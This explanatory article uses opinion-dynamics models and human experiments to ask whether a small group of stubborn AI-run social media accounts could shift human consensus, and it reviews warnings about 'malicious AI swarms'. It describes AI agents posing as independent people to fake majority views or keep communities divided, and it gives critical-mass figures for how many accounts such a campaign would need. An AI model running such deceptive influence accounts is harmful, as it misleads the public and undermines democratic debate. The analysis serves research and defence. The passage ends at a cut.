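# Can a small group of AI-run accounts that never change position shift what a human population agrees on?

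## The question and the terms it needs

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views, and public opinion as a whole, change as people influence one another. Researchers, many of them physicists, write a simple rule for how one person responds to others, apply it to a large simulated population and work out what opinions that population ends up with. Since the 1990s, some have included a few members who influence others but never change their own minds. In several well-known models, those few eventually persuade everyone else, even if they make up only 1% of the population.

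A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to produce text. An operator can now have an LLM write the posts and replies of a social media account, and can instruct it never to change its position. Can a small group of such AI-run accounts shift what a human population agrees on? Models of how opinions spread allow it, but only under certain assumptions about how people respond, who else is arguing and how much attention the accounts get. Each assumption can be checked separately.

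In a hypothetical online community of 10,000 members, 9,900 are people and 100 are AI-run accounts. The people start out agreeing on position A, and the accounts all argue for position B.

### Agents, contacts and an update rule

In every opinion dynamics model, agents represent the members of the population, and each agent holds an opinion. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists the usual formats for an opinion: a yes or no, a survey scale from 0 to 10, or any number within a range. The model also fixes who can influence whom. In the simplest arrangement, the complete graph, every agent can meet every other agent. More realistic networks have a few very well-connected agents and many with hardly any contacts.

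An update rule determines how an agent changes its opinion after hearing others. Most of the classic results come from two such rules, averaging and copying. Under averaging, a woman at 4 on the 0-to-10 scale who gives equal weight to herself and to two friends at 6 and 8 moves to 6. Under copying, an agent adopts the opinion of a single contact. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) sets out the standard version, the voter model. At each step, an agent is picked at random, and if it is the kind that can change, it adopts the opinion of one of its contacts, also picked at random. A round is the model time in which each agent updates once on average, so in the community of 10,000 it takes 10,000 picks.

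On a complete graph, each person can copy any of 9,999 others, 100 of which are AI-run accounts, so only about 99 of the 9,900 acts of copying in a round have an AI-run account as their source. But these accounts never change position, while a person who has moved to B can drift back to A in the next round.

A stubborn agent influences others but never changes its own position. Physicists mostly call such an agent a "zealot", or sometimes an "inflexible". *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) uses "committed agents" for those who consistently argue for one opinion and are immune to influence. Starnini and colleagues point out that the zealots in an early paper from 2003 could waver and then return to the opinion they favoured, and that the word only later came to mean someone who never changes position. Everyone else in the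 population is a persuadable person, called a "susceptible" agent in the physics papers.

Consensus, in the strict sense, is the state in which all persuadable people hold the same opinion or follow the same practice. No large society reaches it, and looser definitions can give conflicting results. Starnini and colleagues compare a population split 85% against and 15% for, with nobody neutral, to one with 10% at either end and 80% neutral. The first has the larger majority, but opinions in the second are closer together on average. Which is nearer to consensus depends on the measure, so anyone claiming that accounts have "shifted the consensus" needs to say which measure they are using.

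### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A campaign could change what people privately believe or only what they say. *Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20 about the gap between their posts and their private views. Users with larger audiences posted less often, felt less support and were less likely to voice an opinion. Those who did speak often adjusted what they said to fit what they took to be the group's norm. These findings are self-reported and correlational, so they do not establish that the audience causes the silence, but they are a good reason not to infer people's beliefs directly from their posts.

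Belief and expression can also respond to different kinds of pressure. Kamińska, Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron (2026), in *Targeting Behavior or Intention?*, built a model in which each agent has an expressed opinion and a private one. An agent whose two opinions match changes what it expresses only if every contact in a small sample (three, in the runs they plot) expresses the opposite view. An agent whose two opinions differ will start expressing its private view if just one contact expresses that view. Social pressure changes an agent's private opinion only when the whole sample agrees with what the agent is already saying, so an agent in this model can come to believe something it was saying without believing.

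The model also includes an outside source that always promotes the same option, much like a stubborn agent. While few agents had adopted the option, pressure on expression raised adoption more than pressure on private opinion did. Once most had adopted it, pressure on private opinion worked better. The model is about green products, and its agents all meet one another, so the numbers do not transfer to politics. Its real-world example is the Irish levy on plastic bags, which cut their use in shops by about 90% by raising the cost of taking a bag, regardless of what shoppers thought about plastic.

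A convention is a choice that benefits a person only because others make it too. *The Emergence of Consensus* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a convention as "customary, expected and self-enforcing", and gives the example of the word "spam" for junk email. Nobody decreed that word, but anyone who used a private one would not be understood. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) adds the side of a crowded pavement on which people walk, and the Spanish word for "only", which writers mostly spelled "sólo" for about a century before returning to "solo" in the 2010s. A person switches spelling because enough others have, without having to be persuaded that the new spelling is true. The paper notes that a social norm works in much the same way, except that people often punish those who break it.

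A number of accounts that is enough for one outcome can therefore be far too small for another. Under the copying rule, the 100 accounts eventually win over all 9,900 people. Models of conventions usually require more than one exposure before an agent switches. In the naming game, a standard model in which pairs of agents try to agree on a name for something, an agent who knows only A and hears B remembers both names, and drops A only after another encounter with B. The critical mass is the smallest share of stubborn agents that overturns an established consensus. Xie and colleagues put it at about 10% for this game, or roughly 1,000 accounts in a population of 10,000.

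The last possibility is that the population never reaches agreement. Mobilia and colleagues placed equal numbers of stubborn agents on both sides of a question and found that a few were enough to prevent consensus, or even a solid majority. The effect depended on the number of stubborn agents rather than their share of the population, so in that model a large public is no safer than a small one. An operator who wants a disagreement to continue could run accounts on both sides. Average opinion would then stay near the middle, and researchers who tracked only the average might well conclude that the campaign had no effect.

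### The warning about AI swarms

The question became topical on 22 January 2026, when *Science* published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a warning by 22 researchers, including Baronchelli. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to the responses they get, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. An operator could have these accounts always argue for the same position, which would make them stubborn agents even though their wording kept changing.

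The article's central argument is about what people think other people think. Agents plant the same story in communities that have little to do with each other and "like" the posts that carry it. A reader who sees the view in several unconnected places, apparently from people in different political camps, takes it for the majority view. According to the article, people adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence, so the reader's opinion shifts and the reader perhaps passes the story on. Agreement among many people is good evidence if they made up their minds independently, but here the reader is counting accounts that one operator runs. The article calls the result "synthetic consensus". It also describes the reverse tactic, in which agents feed each community its own version of events so that the groups never find common ground. The article touches on all four outcomes without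 separating them.

*Science* published the piece as a Policy Forum, a format for arguments about policy. It reports no experiment and gives no estimate of how many accounts would be enough. It describes the harms as "conditional claims", more likely where ranking systems, advertising markets and moderation reward coordinated messages, and less likely if people move to smaller communities or rely more on verified outlets.

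Some steps in the argument have evidence behind them. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory work in which LLMs shifted deep-seated beliefs. Their main historical case supports the argument less clearly. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed operation, ran a Twitter campaign that had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this to show the limits of human staff, who are expensive and slow to try new things, and they expect AI to lift those limits. It may, but the campaign could have had the same result because audiences were hard to reach or persuade, and cheaper writing alone solves neither problem.

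Two of the 22, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and Jonas Kunst, returned to the subject in October with new co-authors in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026). They write that there is no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and AI systems to come first. They also distinguish true swarms from AI-assisted writing and from centrally managed networks of fake personas. These distinctions matter less for the mathematics, since a persona directed by staff can be just as stubborn as an autonomous one.

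It is still unclear whether AI-enabled influence campaigns change public opinion. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion. Newer work such as *IO Factory* (2026) simulates AI-enabled campaigns at scale, which helps show how one might operate but cannot establish how people would react.

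### What has to be true for the few to win

For 100 accounts to win over 9,900 people as they do in the simplest copying model, six things have to hold.

1. People copy or average what they hear. Starnini and colleagues catalogue other reactions: in some models people move away from a message they dislike, or ignore any view too far from their own. People may also have an anchor, the pull of their own starting view, which persists however much they hear from others. Against an anchor, the accounts might shift people part of the way and then get no further.

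2. Nobody opposes them. Real communities contain people who will not budge either. In the model of Mobilia and colleagues average opinion settles at the balance between the stubborn camps, so 100 immovable defenders of A would hold the 100 accounts to a draw.

3. The accounts are heard. On a complete graph an AI-run account gets exactly as much attention as anyone else. On a platform, a new account with no followers may reach nobody, and a busy one in a popular group may reach thousands. Effective weight is how much one AI-run account counts, relative to one ordinary person, in what people read and heed. With a weight of 10 the 100 accounts would count like 1,000 people, and with a weight of 0.1 like ten.

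4. Their messages persuade. Under the copying rule, to hear an opinion is to adopt it. Baronchelli mentions an older theory from psychology, social impact theory, on which a group's influence depends on how credible or persuasive its members are and how close they are to the listener, as well as on how many they are. The simplest copying model keeps only the number.

5. The accounts last, and they hold their position. A slow drift towards B needs many rounds, and a platform may remove the accounts long before it is complete. Nor is it certain that an LLM will stay on message for months. In the *Science* article Schroeder and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that groups of AI agents could develop new norms and abandon the constraints their designers gave them.

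6. Nobody can tell who they are. A persuadable agent in a model copies a stubborn agent as readily as it copies a friend. A person who learned that 100 agreeing voices belonged to one operator would have good reason to count them as one voice, or as none. Several of the remedies in the *Science* article work on this point, among them labels on posts that probably come from a swarm and stronger proof that an account belongs to a real person, who could still post anonymously.

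## How agents who never change their minds draw in people who copy or average

Suppose first that the 100 members who favour B can change their minds. In the voter model, support for B rises when an A supporter copies a B supporter and falls when a B supporter copies an A supporter. On a complete graph these events are equally likely, because each needs one supporter of each opinion and they differ only in which one is picked to copy the other. Support for B therefore moves up and down at random until it reaches zero or 10,000. According to Mobilia and colleagues, the chance that everyone ends up holding an opinion equals the share of the population that held it at the start, which is 1% for B.

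If 100 AI-run accounts take their place, and nobody else is stubborn, the chance becomes 100%.

### The arithmetic of a single round

The reason is easiest to see when the 9,900 persuadable people are evenly split, with 4,950 holding A and 4,950 holding B. In the next round, each person copies someone once on average. About 2,500 people move from A to B, because they can pick up B from either the 4,950 people who hold it or the 100 accounts. About 2,450 move the other way, because they can pick up A only from other people. B gains roughly 50 supporters, all because of the accounts, since the conversions between people cancel out.

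The same cancellation happens at every stage, which makes the equation short. Let x be the share of persuadable people who hold B, and let z be the accounts' share of the whole population, here 1%. In each round a fraction z of the people still at A copy an account, and nothing offsets their move:

rate of change of x = z(1 − x)

If everyone starts at A, the solution is

x = 1 − e^(−zt)

where t is the number of rounds. Mobilia and colleagues derive a more general version, with stubborn agents on both sides, by letting the population grow without limit while the shares stay fixed.

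With z at 1%, the time constant is 1/z, or 100 rounds. On average, half the people hold B after 69 rounds, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Single runs typically differ from the average by four or five percentage points at round 100. The expected number of people still holding A falls below one after about 920 rounds. Once the last person switches to B, A cannot return, because nobody is left to copy it from.

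Unlike models of conventions, this rule has no critical mass. Ten accounts would also eventually convert everyone, with a time constant of 1,000 rounds, and so would a single account, with a time constant of 10,000. Whether that matters in practice depends on how long a round lasts. In each round, every person reconsiders the question and adopts someone's answer, which happens much less often than reading a post. If people did this daily, the 100 accounts would convert 63% of them in a little over three months, but if they did it monthly, it would take more than eight years.

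### Opponents who are just as stubborn

Now let 200 of the human members hold A whatever they hear. That leaves 9,700 persuadable people, and they now face a pull in each direction. With z₁ for the accounts' share of the population and z₂ for the share of stubborn defenders,

rate of change of x = z₁(1 − x) − z₂x

The two flows balance when x = z₁/(z₁ + z₂). For 100 accounts against 200 defenders, that is one third, or about 3,230 people. The starting point doesn't affect this balance, so the same third would hold B in the end even if everyone had begun at B. The population also approaches the balance faster than it approached the earlier consensus, with a time constant of 33 rounds, because 3% of the population is now stubborn.

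The people who make up the third holding B keep changing. Everyone goes on copying, so each person switches between A and B and spends about a third of the time at B. A pollster would see a stable 33%, while a researcher who followed individuals would see constant switching.

Mobilia and colleagues checked the ratio in simulations with 1,000 voters. For example, with 162 stubborn agents on one side and 18 on the other, support averaged 90% to 10%, the same split as among the stubborn agents.

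Their model gives every agent the same persuasive strength. To relax that, give each AI-run account an effective weight w, so that a persuadable person is w times as likely to copy it as to copy a given ordinary member. The long-run share at B becomes

x = w·z₁/(w·z₁ + z₂)

The table applies this to the 100 accounts and shows what percentage of persuadable people hold B in the long run.

| Stubborn defenders of A | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 | Weight 10 |
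|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 200 | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

If no defenders hold permanently to the opposing view, the weight people give the accounts affects only how fast opinion shifts. The time constant is about 1,000 rounds at a weight of 0.1 and 11 rounds at a weight of 10. With any defenders, weight also affects the outcome. Accounts that people mostly ignore would still convert the whole community if unopposed, but ten defenders out of 10,000 people are enough to limit them to half. The unopposed case is therefore a poor guide to real disputes, where ten such people are easy to find.

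Most political questions already have committed people on both sides. If 500 people always supported A and 500 always supported B, support for B among everyone else would average 50%. Adding the 100 accounts to the B side would raise that average to 600/1,100, about 55%. Such a shift could decide a close vote, but it would not produce a new consensus.

### Why a few can prevent agreement

The formula gives the average level of support, and actual support fluctuates around it. The size of those fluctuations explains why a few stubborn agents on each side can prevent consensus in a population of any size.

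Call the population N and the number of stubborn agents on each side Z. Two processes set the size of the swings.

- Random copying among ordinary people pushes support away from 50%. Near an even split, it adds about 1/(2N) per round to the variance, the average squared distance from the middle.
- The stubborn agents pull support back, and in each round they remove a fraction 4Z/N of whatever variance has built up.

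The variance stops growing at 1/(8Z), where the two are equal, and this limit doesn't depend on N. A larger population fluctuates less because its random steps average out, but the same few stubborn agents also influence it less.

With 100 stubborn agents on each side, the typical swing is about 3.5 percentage points, whether the population is 10,000 or 10 million, and a split as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about 0.5% of the time. With ten on each side, the typical swing is about 11 points. With one on each side, every split is equally likely, so the population spends as much time near 95 to 5 as near 50 to 50. Mobilia and colleagues also estimate that the time a population takes to move from an even split to a given majority grows exponentially with the number of stubborn agents.

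Population size does affect how long this takes. The 200 stubborn agents restore the balance with a time constant of 50 rounds in the community of 10,000, but it would be 5,000 rounds in a population of a million. A few hundred accounts could in principle keep a whole country divided, but if the country were already close to agreement, they might take longer to break up that agreement than any operator would keep them running.

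Physicists tend to associate stubborn agents with division for this reason, and Starnini and colleagues discuss them under fragmentation rather than consensus. Mobilia and colleagues plotted simulated runs of 1,000 voters next to the results of US presidential elections from 1876 to 2004, in which the winner's share of the vote ranged from 47.8% to about 61%. Some of the simulated runs look similar, but this is weak evidence for the mechanism, because two parties that adjust their platforms to win over the median voter would also produce close elections without any stubborn voters.

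### Averaging instead of copying

People rarely swap one opinion for another wholesale, so it matters whether the result survives under a gentler rule. In the DeGroot model, each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the current opinions of everyone it listens to, including its own:

next opinion of agent i = sum over all agents j of (weight i gives to j) × (current opinion of j)

Each agent's weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. A stubborn agent gives itself a weight of 1, so it never changes its position.

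Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the averaging rule to the social psychologist French, who wanted to measure how much power each member has over a group, and the statistician DeGroot, who wanted a way for several experts to merge their probability estimates into one. DeGroot was recommending a procedure to experts who want to agree, so we need further evidence to show that members of the public behave this way.

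On a scale of opinion, let A be 0 and B be 10. If the 100 B supporters were ordinary people, and everyone averaged over everyone else, the whole community would quickly settle at 0.1, the average of the starting opinions. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, show that on less regular networks each person's influence on the final figure is proportional to their number of contacts.

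If the 100 are AI-run accounts fixed at 10, the first round again moves everyone else to 0.1. The accounts stay at 10, so the second round moves everyone else to about 0.2. Each round closes 1% of the remaining gap, so after t rounds their opinion is 10 × (1 − 0.99^t), which is almost exactly the curve for copying.

The two curves describe very different populations. After 100 rounds, 63% of the people who copy hold B and 37% hold A, while the people who average are all at about 6.3. A yes-or-no poll with its cut-off at 5 would show support for B growing steadily in the copying population. In the averaging population, it would show no support for B until about round 69, when everyone would cross the cut-off together. A researcher relying on this poll could miss the campaign's effect until then and mistake a gradual drift for a sudden change of opinion.

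#### Why one stubborn agent is enough

People who average the opinions they hear cannot move outside the range of those opinions. If every stubborn agent is at 10, the people furthest from 10 are averaging opinions at least as close to 10 as their own, so they cannot move further away. Anyone who listens directly to a stubborn agent moves closer to 10, which pulls that person's listeners closer, and then their listeners. The largest distance between anyone's opinion and 10 can stop shrinking only when it reaches zero.

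Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019) prove in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* that everyone converges to a lone stubborn agent's opinion even if only one ordinary agent gives it any weight, as long as every ordinary agent can influence every other, directly or indirectly. They prove a similar result for a model in which people see only each other's random yes-or-no actions, whose probabilities reflect their opinions.

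These theorems describe the eventual outcome, which can take a very long time to reach. If just one of the 9,900 people listens to an account, giving it a weight of 1%, and the people otherwise average over one another, the time constant is about a million rounds. Ghaderi and Srikant calculate how the wait depends on the shape of the network. On a complete graph with a single fully stubborn agent, it takes roughly as many rounds as there are people, or 10,000 in the running example. For a ring of the same size, where people listen only to the neighbour on either side, Ghaderi and Srikant's upper bound is about 25 million rounds.

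#### Why starting opinions vanish

An opinion can be traced backwards under both rules. Under copying, a person took their current opinion from a contact, who took it from another contact, and so on. The chain ends if it reaches a stubborn agent, since stubborn agents copy nobody. Otherwise it ends at the opinion somebody held at the start of the simulation.

In the running example, each link in the chain has about a 1% chance of leading to an account. After 100 rounds, 37% of chains still reach back to an original opinion. After 1,000 rounds, fewer than one in 10,000 do. People have overwritten the original opinions until almost no trace is left, without anyone having refuted them.

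Ghaderi and Srikant prove an equivalent result for averaging. Each person's final opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn agents' opinions. The weight on each stubborn agent is the probability that a random walk through the network, starting from that person, reaches that agent before any other stubborn one. Suppose 100 accounts hold at 10, 200 stubborn people hold at 0, and everyone is connected to everyone else. A walk then reaches an account first one time in three, so everyone persuadable ends up at 3.3. The ratio formula still holds, but it now gives a compromise that all persuadable people share, whereas under copying it described a divided population.

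#### Two stubborn agents who disagree

On networks where people have different contacts, they settle on different compromises. Ghaderi and Srikant consider people in a line with a stubborn agent at each end. If the line has 11 members and the agents' opinions are fixed at 0 and 10, the opinions of the people between them settle at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. No two people agree, even though everyone between the ends still takes their neighbours' opinions into account.

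Opinions settle in this way only because everyone hears all their contacts in every round. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) study people who meet one at a time, at random, and move part of the way towards the other person's opinion. If stubborn agents disagree with one another, ordinary people's opinions never settle. Someone who meets a defender of A moves a little closer to 0 and drifts back up after next meeting the other side, although their average opinion over a long period is stable. If people move the whole way at each meeting, they are copying, so the voter model with stubborn agents is a special case of this model.

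Acemoglu and colleagues also compare how strongly stubborn agents influence different people. In large networks where influence spreads quickly and few links lead to stubborn agents, they find that nearly everyone's opinion has about the same long-run average and fluctuates by about the same amount. They caution that people with identical averages can still disagree at any given moment.

### A single stubborn agent in an endless crowd

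In a finite, connected population, every backward chain eventually reaches a stubborn agent, but in an infinite population it may never reach one. Mobilia's 2003 paper *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* helped to start this line of research. It models one zealot, of the early kind that could waver, on an infinite grid where people copy only their nearest neighbours and the rest of the population starts evenly split.

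The outcome depends on the dimension of the grid. Along a line, everyone eventually settles on the zealot's opinion. The gap from full agreement shrinks with the square root of time, so halving it takes four times as long. Everyone also settles on the zealot's opinion on a flat grid, but the gap shrinks only with the logarithm of time. Halving it requires squaring the elapsed time, from 1,000 rounds to a million and then to a trillion. In three dimensions or more, most people never settle on the zealot's opinion, because the zealot's influence fades with distance. In one case Mobilia calculates, a person about three steps away ends up favouring the zealot's opinion less than 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no zealot.

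Mobilia's explanation uses a known property of random walks. On a line or a flat grid, a random walk is certain to reach any given point eventually, so every chain of copying leads back to the zealot. In three dimensions, a walk has enough room to wander off and never reach that point, and a person whose chain misses the zealot has not been influenced by it.

Online communities are finite, and under this rule even a single stubborn agent would eventually bring everyone in a population of 10,000 to its position. The infinite-grid result is more useful for understanding very large populations. In a country of tens of millions, most chains of influence will not reach a small group of accounts within any realistic period, and the effect will be concentrated among people close to them.

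The influence of stubborn agents also depends on their position. Mobilia and colleagues placed two opposing stubborn agents side by side on a square grid of 1,000 voters and found that they largely neutralised each other. The rest of the population spent most of its time near agreement on one opinion or the other, as it would have without them. The same two agents had much more effect when placed far apart. Yildiz and colleagues (2013) studied which positions give stubborn agents the most influence under the copying rule, and *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (Hunter and Zaman, 2018) is related work.

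### A population with something to fall back on

A recent model changes one feature of these rules and has a very different outcome. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe, 2026) models people who remember only a limited number of each contact's recent statements, some of which may reach them late. At each step everyone expresses either A or B, and a person's belief is the probability that they will express B.

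In the main simulations, people remember five statements per contact. The chance that a person expresses B is 5%, plus 10 percentage points for each remembered statement that favoured B, averaged over the person's contacts. It therefore ranges from 5% for someone who remembers only A to 55% for someone who remembers only B. This is equivalent to people giving half their weight to what they have heard and half to a fixed baseline of 10%. With no bots present, everyone settles at expressing B 10% of the time, whatever the shape of the network.

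Singh and colleagues then add a bot, an agent that never updates and expresses B at a constant rate, which they call its strength. Their main theorem is that a single bot raises everyone's belief in B if and only if its strength exceeds the level at which people would have settled without it.

The threshold determines whether a bot raises or lowers belief in B. In the simulations, a bot that expressed B 80% of the time and had a fifth of everyone's attention raised belief from 10% to about 33%. A bot that expressed B only 5% of the time lowered belief to about 8%, because people heard B less often than before. Only a bot exactly at the resting level has no effect. An account that argues for B every time has a strength of 100%, so the 100 accounts in the running example would always exceed the threshold.

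In this model, how far the 100 accounts move people depends on how much attention they get. If they had 1% of everyone's attention, as they do on a complete graph, the model's formula gives a final belief in B of 11.8%, up from 10%. With 20%, it gives 40%. The voter model, with the same accounts and no opposition, predicts 100% in both cases.

Singh and colleagues also work out when opposing bots cancel each other out, and suggest that defenders could use the result to design counter-bots. The bots cancel out when their distances above and below the resting level, weighted by the attention each bot gets, add up to zero for every person. If the resting level is 10%, an attacking bot that always says B is 90 points above it, and a defending bot that almost never says B is only 10 points below it. The defenders would therefore need nine times as much attention to cancel out the attackers completely,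 whereas under copying, equal numbers on each side give an even split. These figures are illustrative, since the model was not fitted to data on real people.

The baseline, not forgetting, protects this population, because it supplies half of every update and talk cannot change it. As the baseline's weight approaches zero, the formula approaches the old result, in which everyone ends up at the bot's position. The voter model has no baseline term, and Mobilia and colleagues write that a voter can be seen as having no self-confidence.

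Confidence in one's current opinion would not stop the accounts from eventually bringing everyone to their position. In the DeGroot model, a person can give 90% of her weight to her own opinion and only 10% to the average of everyone else's. The accounts then need about 1,000 rounds instead of 100, but they still succeed, because her current opinion has already shifted towards theirs. The outcome changes only if she keeps some weight on a view that stays fixed, which Ghaderi and Srikant's equations allow. If all 9,900 people kept just 10% of their weight on their original opinion of 0, the 100 accounts would move them to only about 0.8 on the 10-point scale.

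## How large a committed minority must be to overturn a shared convention

A fixed starting view or the need to match other people can stop a few stubborn agents from persuading everyone. The naming game models the need to match other people.

In the version Xie and colleagues studied, a thing has two names, A and B, and each agent keeps a list of one or both. At each step, the simulation picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker says a name from its list, choosing at random if it has two. If that name is already on the listener's list, both agents delete the other name. Otherwise, the listener adds the new name to its list. An AI-run account has only B on its list and never changes the list.

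Suppose Maya and Tom are two of the 9,900 people, all of whom start with A.

| Meeting | Name spoken | Maya's list afterwards | Tom's list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any meeting | none | A | A |
| An account speaks to Maya | B | A and B | A |
| Maya speaks to Tom | B | A and B | A and B |
| A friend speaks to Maya | A | A | A and B |
| An account speaks to Tom | B | A | B |

Maya learned B, passed it on and still went back to A. Tom switched because he heard B twice without hearing A in between, which rarely happens when nearly everyone says A. In the first rounds, the 100 accounts teach B to about 99 people per round. A person who knows both names then goes back to A about 99 times out of 100, so only about one of those 99 people drops A, whereas all 99 would have switched under the copying rule.

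### Why the majority wins people back

Let a, b and m be the shares of the whole population who are persuadable and know only A, only B, or both names, and let z be the accounts' share. The four add up to 1. For a large population in which anyone can meet anyone, the equations of Xie and colleagues, relettered to fit this community, are:

rate of change of a = −ab + m² + ma − za

rate of change of b = −ab + m² + mb + 1.5zm

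The term ab covers meetings between someone who knows only A and someone who knows only B, after which the listener knows both. When two people who know both names meet, they settle on A or B equally often, which gives m². The terms ma and mb cover meetings between a person who knows both names and a person who knows one. As Baronchelli explains, three out of four such meetings end with both people using the single name, and in the fourth the person who knew one name learns the other. The last term in each line comes from the accounts. It has a factor of 1.5 in the second line because a person who knows both names can settle on B either by hearing it from an account or by saying it to one.

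Without any accounts, subtracting the second line from the first gives

rate of change of (a − b) = m(a − b)

Whichever name is ahead therefore gets further ahead. In the copying model, its lead stays the same on average.

The accounts reduce A's lead at a rate of z(a + 1.5m). At first nothing opposes them, but the people they influence come to know both names, and the majority can win those people back. As m grows, the majority restores A's lead faster, until the two rates are equal. With 100 accounts, that happens when about 9,800 people know only A, about 100 know both names and two or three know only B.

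### The critical mass of about 10%

Adding accounts shifts the balance only gradually until they reach a threshold. With 900 accounts, about 7,400 of the remaining 9,100 people would still know only A. Xie and colleagues calculate that the balance disappears when the committed share reaches 9.789%, or 979 accounts. Just below that level, 65% of the population still know only A, while just above it everyone ends up with B.

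The jump occurs because the equations have two points of balance below the critical mass. One is the stable state in which A dominates. The other is a threshold beyond which support for B would keep growing until the population reached consensus on B. Adding accounts brings the two points closer together, and at 9.789% they meet and vanish, leaving consensus on B as the only state in which the population can settle. Someone who tracked A's popularity while an operator slowly added accounts would see a comfortable majority until shortly before the collapse.

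In a finite population, chance can carry support past the point of no return even when there are fewer accounts than the critical mass. Xie and colleagues find that the expected wait then grows exponentially with the size of the population, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. Above the critical mass, the wait grows with the logarithm of the population size, so doubling the population adds only a fixed number of rounds. Under this rule too, 100 accounts would eventually convert the community of 10,000, but their share is so far below the threshold that the wait would be too long to matter in practice.

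Xie and colleagues mention the American civil-rights movement as a possible precedent, since it began shortly after African Americans passed 10% of the population. The comparison is weak because the members of a demographic group do not all hold one fixed position, and because the 10% threshold comes from one particular update rule.

### How the rules move the threshold

Small changes to the rule shift the figure. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, examined a version in which only the listener updates. In their equations, a state in which A survives can exist only if

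z² − 14z + 1 ≥ 0

For a minority, this means that z can be at most 7 − 4√3, or about 7.2%. In the community of 10,000, that lowers the requirement from 979 accounts to 718, probably because speakers no longer correct themselves. Under the standard rule, a person who knows both names and says A to an A user immediately drops B, and most of the people she talks to are A users. The listener-only rule may be closer to social media, where writers often never learn how readers reacted to their posts.

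The evidence that a threshold exists seems stronger than the evidence for any particular value. In *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) added two adjustable parameters to the naming game and still found a critical mass, with fast consensus above it and exponentially slow consensus below. The threshold is lower when everyone else starts out spread over many names than when they already agree on one, according to *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015).

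#### One agent among 327

A model in which people meet in groups gives a much lower figure. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) simulated a naming game among 327 pupils at a French high school, using wearable-sensor records of who had spent time with whom.

One member of a group speaks and the rest listen. If every listener already knows the spoken name, the group agrees on it with a certain probability. Otherwise, the listeners who didn't know the name add it to their lists, and nobody deletes anything. When the probability of agreement was about one in three, a single committed agent, 0.3% of the school, converted everyone else, an outcome that was typical of 95% of the runs. When groups always agreed as soon as they could, as in the standard naming game, the same agent made no progress.

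Reluctant people are easier to convert in this model because they are reluctant to delete any name, including the new one, B. An anchor would instead tie them to the old name. Under the standard rule, the majority keeps removing B from people's lists. If groups often fail to agree, B stays on those lists and people keep repeating it. When Iacopini and colleagues lowered the probability of agreement further, both names remained in use.

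Iacopini and colleagues ran the same model on contact data from other settings, including a workplace, a scientific conference, an email network and the US Congress, with 3% of agents committed. The three regimes appeared in each setting: coexistence when agreement was difficult, takeover by the minority in a middle range, and survival of the old name when agreement was easy. The middle range was wider when groups were very small or very large than when they were of intermediate size. Nobody knows where real groups fall in that range. The researchers say their main limitation is relying on a single theoretical framework, which they propose to test with laboratory experiments.

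#### Committed people on both sides

If people simply copied one another, 100 accounts facing 200 stubborn defenders would still win a third of the persuadable people, but conventions tend to be all or nothing. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) reports that in models with a committed group on each side, equal groups balance each other, while unequal groups produce consensus on the larger group's choice. That result cannot hold for very small groups challenging an established convention. In the naming game, 200 accounts alone are too few to overturn A, and adding 100 committed defenders of A should not make it easier.

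### The experiment with human groups

Centola, Becker and colleagues ran the best-known test with people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired the members of a group at random, showed both partners a picture of a face and asked them to type a name for it. Partners earned 10 cents each if they typed the same name and lost 10 cents each if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero (*Supplementary Materials*).

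After each round, participants saw what their partner had typed. They did not know who the partner was or how many people were in the group, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed. Every group still settled on one name. The researchers' confederates in the group then all began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and kept to it until the end. Participants could not tell confederates from other players. If the confederates were computer bots, as Ye and Zino describe them, the experiment closely resembles the use of hidden automated accounts, except that these bots could only repeat a name and could not argue for it.

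The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, the committed minority made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other.

- In the five groups below 25%, the largest minority was 21%. All five attempts failed. On average, only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name in the final round.
- In the five groups at or above 25%, the new name won over most of the ordinary participants every time. Minorities of 25% to 27% reached between 72% and 100% of them, and a minority of 31% reached everyone.

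In one of the pairs, the successful minority had just one more member than the unsuccessful one.

#### Why people needed more than 10%

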